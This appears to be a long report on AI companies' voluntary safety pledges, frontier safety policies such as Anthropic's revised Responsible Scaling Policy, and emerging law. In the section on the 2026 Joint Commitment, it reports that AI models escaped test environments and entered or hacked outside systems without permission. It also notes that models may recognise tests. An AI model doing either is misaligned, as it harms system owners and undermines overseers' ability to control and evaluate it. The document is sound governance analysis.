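| Reports from outsiders | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 2 |
| Labelling | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content | 4 |
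| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits and test results | 7 |
| Societal risks | Research harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 |
| Society's challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and AI education | 3 |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

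The July text applied only to models more powerful than those already released, which included OpenAI's GPT-4. Read literally, it let a company release models slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing them. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Biden's executive order on AI was later revoked, but the commitments were never withdrawn.

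### How sixteen companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues tested whether the signatories had kept their commitments. They took 30 phrases from the commitments and, for each phrase, gave a company 1 if its own published documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 if they did not. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

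The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%, or four. At least one company scored perfectly on six of the eight commitments, so most were achievable.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points in total. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points, and the other 11 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero.

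This weakness has little effect on the overall score. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and the security of model weights for only three, so a company that shows no evidence of protecting its weights from theft could still score 90%.

### What the scores can and cannot show

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it detects disloyal employees, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think most companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business.

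Some commitments also suited some companies badly. The commitment to protect model weights covered only unreleased weights, and Meta had released the weights of its main models for anyone to download. Several signatories mostly did not develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

High scores also warrant caution. A company could earn the point for advancing AI safety research by publishing evidence that it had done some, however little that research affected its products. The evidence also came entirely from the companies being scored.

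Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed anything, because the study did not compare signatories with other companies or with their own earlier conduct. Its automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signing, so a company could receive credit for something it was already doing.

The pattern of scores doesn't settle the matter either. Earlier signatories tended to do better, and the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These companies were also among the largest AI developers, with more staff to test models and write reports. Two indicators measured whether a company had a forum for sharing information and whether that forum shared information about risks, so joining the Frontier Model Forum may itself have earned points. Apple had signed only five months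 before the cutoff for evidence. Self-selection complicated the studies of Responsible Care in the same way.

Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory report, six months after signing, what it has done about each commitment and what it would not have done otherwise. They also recommend more precise wording and commitments tailored to each company's role. The reports would take fairly little effort, and although companies would still be describing themselves, outsiders would have specific claims to check.

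### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories were a more international group than those of the White House commitments, and included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States.

Each company promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the risks below those thresholds.

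Suppose a company decides that its models must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, but tests show that a new model does. The company trains the model to refuse these requests, adds a filter and tests again. If people can still get that help, the company should not release the model and may have to stop developing it.

The promise to stop if a model reached a risk threshold was much more demanding than anything in the 2023 text, because keeping it could mean abandoning an entire product. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and judged for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A company could avoid ever having to stop by setting a threshold that no model was likely to reach.

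Even a well-intentioned company would find it hard to write a precise threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published as a model for other developers. The framework has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework names two sets of test questions for measuring a model's knowledge, but someone still has to decide which score means the barriers have fallen too far.

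### How many companies published a policy

Three of the original signatories (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) already had a policy when they signed. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published one. Eight had still not done so in November 2025.

The rise from three to 12 is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their policies in the first days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. They might have written them anyway, but the timing suggests the deadline mattered. After it passed, the remaining companies faced no penalty for being late, and the count stopped rising.

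Later counts are harder to interpret because the law has begun to require what the companies promised. Zhang and colleagues explain that since 1 January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and that New York passed a similar law in December 2025. A company that publishes its first policy now may be doing so to comply with state law.

The count also doesn't measure whether companies kept the more important promise. Anyone can check a company's website for a policy, but to know whether the company should have stopped developing a model, an outsider would need its test results and enough access to judge the quality of the tests.

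In China, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and gained five new signatories. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results, so outsiders struggle to check them, as they do with American companies' protection of model weights.

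### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pledge at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI.

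All six had also signed the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the higher scorers in Wang's study, are not among the six.

The pledge followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

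1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
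4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The pledge contains no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with people who misused AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break their public promises.

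### The case for the new pledge

Londono (2026) supports the pledge in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government. He considers it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing the technology unanswered.

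The fourth layer addresses the problem that an internal team reporting only to executives can't do much when they disagree with it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the pledge, the team would also report to directors whose job includes making sure that somebody fixes the problem. INPO similarly got further at Peach Bottom once it took its findings to the utility's board.

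How well this works depends on the board. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta as its chief executive, and he also chairs the board whose committee would oversee the company's controls.

More generally, voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and use the same approach in several countries, an advantage Wang and colleagues acknowledge despite their criticisms. This is useful because nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model. A law passed in 2023 might have required tests that later models made obsolete.

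The promise to stop models from hacking other systems may also be easier to police than the others. The owner of a system hacked by a model has a strong reason to investigate and complain, much as Verizon complained about T-Mobile's advertisements. However, many intrusions may go unnoticed, and the pledge itself imposes no penalty in response to a complaint.

### Whether the companies have reason to keep it

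Critics doubt that pledges can change how the companies behave while racing one another. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the harm.

In terms of the inequality set out earlier, the pledge adds no formal sanction, and the threat of a federal law was weak when the companies signed. Trump opposed new legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change and an "elusive" consensus had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The companies had reputations to protect after several embarrassing incidents, and probably also wanted the president's goodwill. Either motive could explain why they signed without giving them much reason to pay for a thorough audit that nobody outside the company will read.

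They also disagreed about whether the pledge was only a first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Zuckerberg told reporters much the same. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as an achievement in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the administration shares Sacks's view, the reference to future laws will put little pressure on anyone.

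### Who may assess a frontier developer

The third layer is the main advance on the earlier pledges, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not specify what qualifications an assessor needs, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply even if their assessments differed greatly in quality.

One developer might give experienced evaluators full access to its models and let them choose what to test, while another might hire the firm that helped design its controls, limit the review to a few of those controls and receive a favourable report. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of the assessors' work. She also wants reports to state which risks the assessors did not examine.

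Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and Fortune discloses this above her article. Accreditation rules would probably bring Schellman business and keep some competitors out. Her description of the gap is still persuasive, because "independent external auditor or evaluator" can cover almost anyone. Her financial interest matters more when she recommends a solution. Accountants and security assessors can check whether a company follows its procedures, but that does not qualify them to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of expertise.

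If developers choose and pay their own assessors, an assessor that reports serious failings may lose the next contract. A nuclear plant, by contrast, could not replace INPO's inspectors with more lenient ones.

Trump seemed to doubt that outside inspection was practical. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, adding that they were very complex.

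The assurance industry has started to develop suitable services. In November, Desai described a new joint service from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. This could help businesses choose products, but testing an agent in use is much narrower than assessing how a developer trains and contains its most powerful models.

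### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, shortly before the White House signing, King Charles met AI leaders including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December.

Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarises the summit's principles. According to the principles, AI is an essential engine of human progress, but it must serve people and the environment. They also describe caution at the frontier as common sense, and say that those with power over the technology should be accountable and that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Other principles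 cover the physical world, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, more fulfilling work and wider access to education.

People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the 10 AI rules that King Charles unveiled. According to Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. No company has publicly agreed to follow the rules, so they barely count as a code by the definition used for the other pledges.

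The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that the principles are meant to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. It would therefore be unfair to judge them as a failed regulation. They may help governments and companies find common language. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the King thought the issue of responsible development had become "even more acute" since the September meeting.

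Some people who welcomed the principles went further than the published summaries do. George Osborne of OpenAI said developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". That would be a demanding commitment if a company had to show it was keeping it. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now had to put the principles into practice. He wanted clear accountability at each stage of a system's life, continued testing, and the ability to intervene when something goes wrong.

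### Comparing the four pledges

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 20 | 6 | No list of signatories |
| Most precise promise | Test models internally and externally | Publish thresholds by February 2025 and stop if risks cannot be kept below them | Set up four layers of control | None |
| Reporting | Publish capabilities, limits and test results | Publish a safety policy | Report to a committee of the board | None |
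| Outside checking | Red-teaming of models, but no monitoring of the pledge | Left to each company | An independent auditor or evaluator, without a definition of either | None |

The pledges have not become steadily stricter. The Seoul text specified a document and a date, so outsiders could quickly count who had complied. The Joint Commitment has the best provision for outside checking, but its reports go to the company's own directors, so the public might never learn of serious problems that an auditor could find at one of the six companies.

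The Seoul and 2026 pledges would be more useful combined. All six signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised to set risk thresholds and stop if they cannot stay below them, and have now also promised to let an outsider assess their controls. A company could ask its assessor to check whether it has kept to its own thresholds and publish the answer. The value of that answer would depend on how strict the thresholds were and whether the company had recently relaxed them.

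## Frontier developers' own safety policies and how they changed

Most companies that published a frontier safety policy after the Seoul summit could copy Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has since revised its policy at least eight times. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

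### How an if-then policy works

The original policy consisted of conditional commitments like those in the later Seoul text. If a model reached a stated level of capability, Anthropic would have to introduce a specified set of safeguards against misuse and theft, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would need.

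Anthropic's original safety policy set up a system that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures cannot keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic later described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

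An if-then policy appeals to a company because it postpones most of the cost. In 2023 no model needed the expensive safeguards, so promising to build them required little immediate spending.

Anthropic expected its policy to force its own teams to take safeguards seriously and to encourage competitors to write similar rules, as it explained when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

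### The revisions before 2026

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and reported several shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of updates. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated its abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had created more than minimal risk.

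Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a list of its own breaches, which few companies do. But it also relaxed the rules it had broken. Version 2.0 of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it abandoned a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change the same month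 it first had to apply the standard.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept the existing ASL-3 protections and changed what Anthropic promised to do about more capable models.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or release | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
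| More capable models | Stricter safety levels that Anthropic would adopt alone | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Theft by states | A stricter security standard for Anthropic | One of the industry-wide recommendations |
| Plans | Outlines of future safeguards | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
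| Outside checking | Expert input on assessments | Full review, but only if a report meets two conditions |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends measures that the company thinks every frontier developer should take. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will promote these measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

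The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic grades in public. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was fairly demanding and measurable, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself. Other goals were easier. Anthropic marked one, to launch ambitious security research projects, as achieved in April once the projects had started.

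Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain why the company believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and they cover some models that it uses internally but has not released. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

An appendix lists the situations in which competitors' behaviour would change Anthropic's obligations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot match their safeguards. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily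 delay development in the meantime.

The first of these may rarely apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a lead that small would struggle to show that no competitor will "soon" catch up.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot control the total risk from AI. If Anthropic paused development to build safeguards while others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

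Anthropic gave three further reasons why the old design was not working. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the trial's results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

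Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as capabilities grew, but it found that they had moved slowly and that federal policy favoured competitiveness. The later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The think tank RAND has described its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic was also concerned that it had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a strong argument for the change, since companies that are penalized for honest assessments will tend to produce optimistic ones, especially when they do the assessing themselves. But giving the decision to someone else would also have addressed the problem.

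Anthropic could have formally kept its promise to pause by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could always comply. The company said it rejected that option because doing so would undermine the policy's purpose.

### Whether the old promise was ever firm

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Critics objected to the word "implied" because they had understood the commitment as binding and believed Anthropic had encouraged that reading.

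Anthropic's 2023 safety policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it promised to press the US government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that its safety commitment was unconditional.

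Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not follow, and they value the new reports, especially those on unreleased models. But they still object that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer breaks a famous promise. In their view, the world would also have learned more from a real pause than from a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as spending a minimum amount on safety or getting board approval before releasing its most capable models.

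The new version of Anthropic's policy is more honest, as its defenders say, but an honest policy can still do little to restrain a company. Anthropic rewrote its commitments before reaching the levels at which they would have become very expensive, so outsiders now have less reason to rely on any company's promise about what it will do when a future safeguard proves costly.

### A threshold that kept moving

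Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated research several times. The threshold matters because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under the 2025 versions of its safety policy, a model reached one threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 replaced that criterion with the ability to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

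Readers asked what that meant, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two such years of progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

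Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend might simply continue. Under this rule, AI could do most of the work of improving AI without meeting the threshold, as long as overall progress did not speed up enough. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

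Four months later Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share prospectus amended on 10 November, in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in a document published with its newest model, Anthropic had concluded that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction.

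Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to delay development only if one of the situations in the appendix applies. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review if it heavily redacts its Risk Report, and it has plans for stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour.

### Weighing risk against competitors' models

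Other developers had already made their policies depend on what competitors did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its security measures as recommendations for the industry, because they would protect society only if other developers took similar steps. Under its 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a capability that people could already get elsewhere might not count.

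There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because an unconditional promise could put the company most willing to keep it at a disadvantage. If someone can already get help with a weapon from a careless company's model, a careful company that refuses the same request may lose customers without preventing any harm. If it falls behind, it may also lose influence over how the industry develops.

Such clauses become a problem when every company has one. Suppose four developers each block 99% of dangerous requests. Each allows its safeguards to be up to two percentage points weaker than its weakest competitor's, on the grounds that such a small difference adds little risk.

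| Next release | Weakest competitor blocks | New model blocks | Dangerous requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 99% | 97% | 3% |
| Company B | 97% | 95% | 5% |
| Company C | 95% | 93% | 7% |
| Company D | 93% | 91% | 9% |
| Company A again | 91% | 89% | 11% |

In the table's invented example, 11 times as many dangerous requests succeed after five releases as at the start, even though no company has broken its policy. A clause can include protection against this. OpenAI said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level even after an adjustment, which would prevent the increase shown in the table. But one careless company could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

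The argument for competitor clauses is also weaker for loss of control than for weapons misuse. A person looking for help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so another may add little danger. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger however badly other companies behave, so two companies with poor control create roughly twice as many chances of an accident as one.

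Anthropic has added some procedural checks on how it compares itself with competitors. If it concludes that the risk from the industry's models is high but relies on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must describe that comparison in its Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, must both approve the report, so executives at least cannot use the argument without disclosing it.

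Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, for which outside experts grade developers on their safety practices, the Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened their commitments to pause. The institute also campaigns on AI safety and called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it has a motive to look for weakened commitments, but anyone can compare two versions of a published policy. The companies may have weakened their commitments because others had, or they may have responded separately to the same commercial pressure and lack of regulation.

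### Commitments that cost something

Anthropic kept its most concrete promise when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to the relevant models in May 2025. These include classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. This is good evidence that a written policy can change what a company does. However, Anthropic also says the cost was reasonable, so this does not show how the company would have handled a ruinous cost.

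In November 2026, Anthropic made a larger sacrifice when it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the decision alongside proposals for legislation. Amodei said that no specific security incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

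Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley argued that people who saw only a delay had missed other costly measures, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work.

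These steps went beyond the written policy, which since April has stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should. They are evidence of its current leaders' intentions more than of whether the policy binds them, because the same leaders could decide differently next time without breaking a rule.

The delay also has to be weighed against the company's speed. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. In early November, an outside assessment found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's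 pace.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading can have many causes, but caution may cost a developer less financially than its executives fear.

Amodei believes a good safety record also helps with hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A hiring advantage would be a private benefit of the kind that sustains other codes, though the only evidence for it is his account.

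Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring effect but rejects the wider strategy. He argues that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic encourages competitors to build dangerous systems faster as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers "woefully inadequate". His earlier *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) credits the company with some costly decisions and a relatively strong safety culture. The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Spreading Anthropic's practices is valuable if careful engineering is enough, but otherwise developers would still be racing to build dangerous systems, even if they followed better practices.

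### Who checks the company's account

Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that meets the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic's officers and governing bodies decide whether each condition is met.

Anthropic's rules on choosing reviewers are more specific than those in the Joint Commitment, which left "independent" undefined. A reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may have no close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Reviewers also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer and has been able to request a review itself.

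But another change narrowed employees' access to the complete Risk Report. Version 3.0 promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version hid too much. Since July, Anthropic has had to show it to only 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company said that as it grew, some information had become too sensitive to share widely.

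Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, a private version of its August Risk Report and extensive internal data for an outside review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR's influence on that decision is unclear, because Anthropic's stated reasons concerned future models and it had already warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold.

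The review was more independent than a company's own report, and METR published a disagreement, but readers still cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate concern. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had taken place and whether they affected its findings. The public can therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, which is more than INPO has ever allowed for nuclear plants.

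Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They may notice problems that a company would leave out of a report, as long as staff feel free to talk to them.

### Two disputes at OpenAI

The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stronger AI safety, accused OpenAI in early 2026 of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied.

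The dispute was over how to read one passage of a document that OpenAI had written and could revise. In advertising, NAD or the ASA would have ruled on such a question. No equivalent body exists for a company's safety framework, so nobody ruled on whether the accusation or the denial was right.

In the other dispute, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside evaluator, was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.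 OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A developer needs to protect secrets, and an employee who works with evaluators could disclose too much. But the three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If their colleagues now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions, outside review will become less informative, even if OpenAI was entitled to dismiss all three.

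## Law, liability and an industry body behind frontier AI commitments

Frontier developers write their own safety policies, but they no longer decide alone what happens when they break them. The European Commission can fine developers under the EU's AI Act, California can sue those that ignore their published policies, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against safety claims that mislead customers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also planning an industry body, but it is not yet clear whether it will have any power over its members.

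### The safety chapter of the European code

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also contains the copyright chapter, sets out one way to meet these duties.

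Under the safety chapter, a company writes and follows a framework much like the policies promised at Seoul. It must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. When it releases a model, it sends its test results and reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. It must normally also use independent evaluators. Deadlines for reporting a serious incident range from two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

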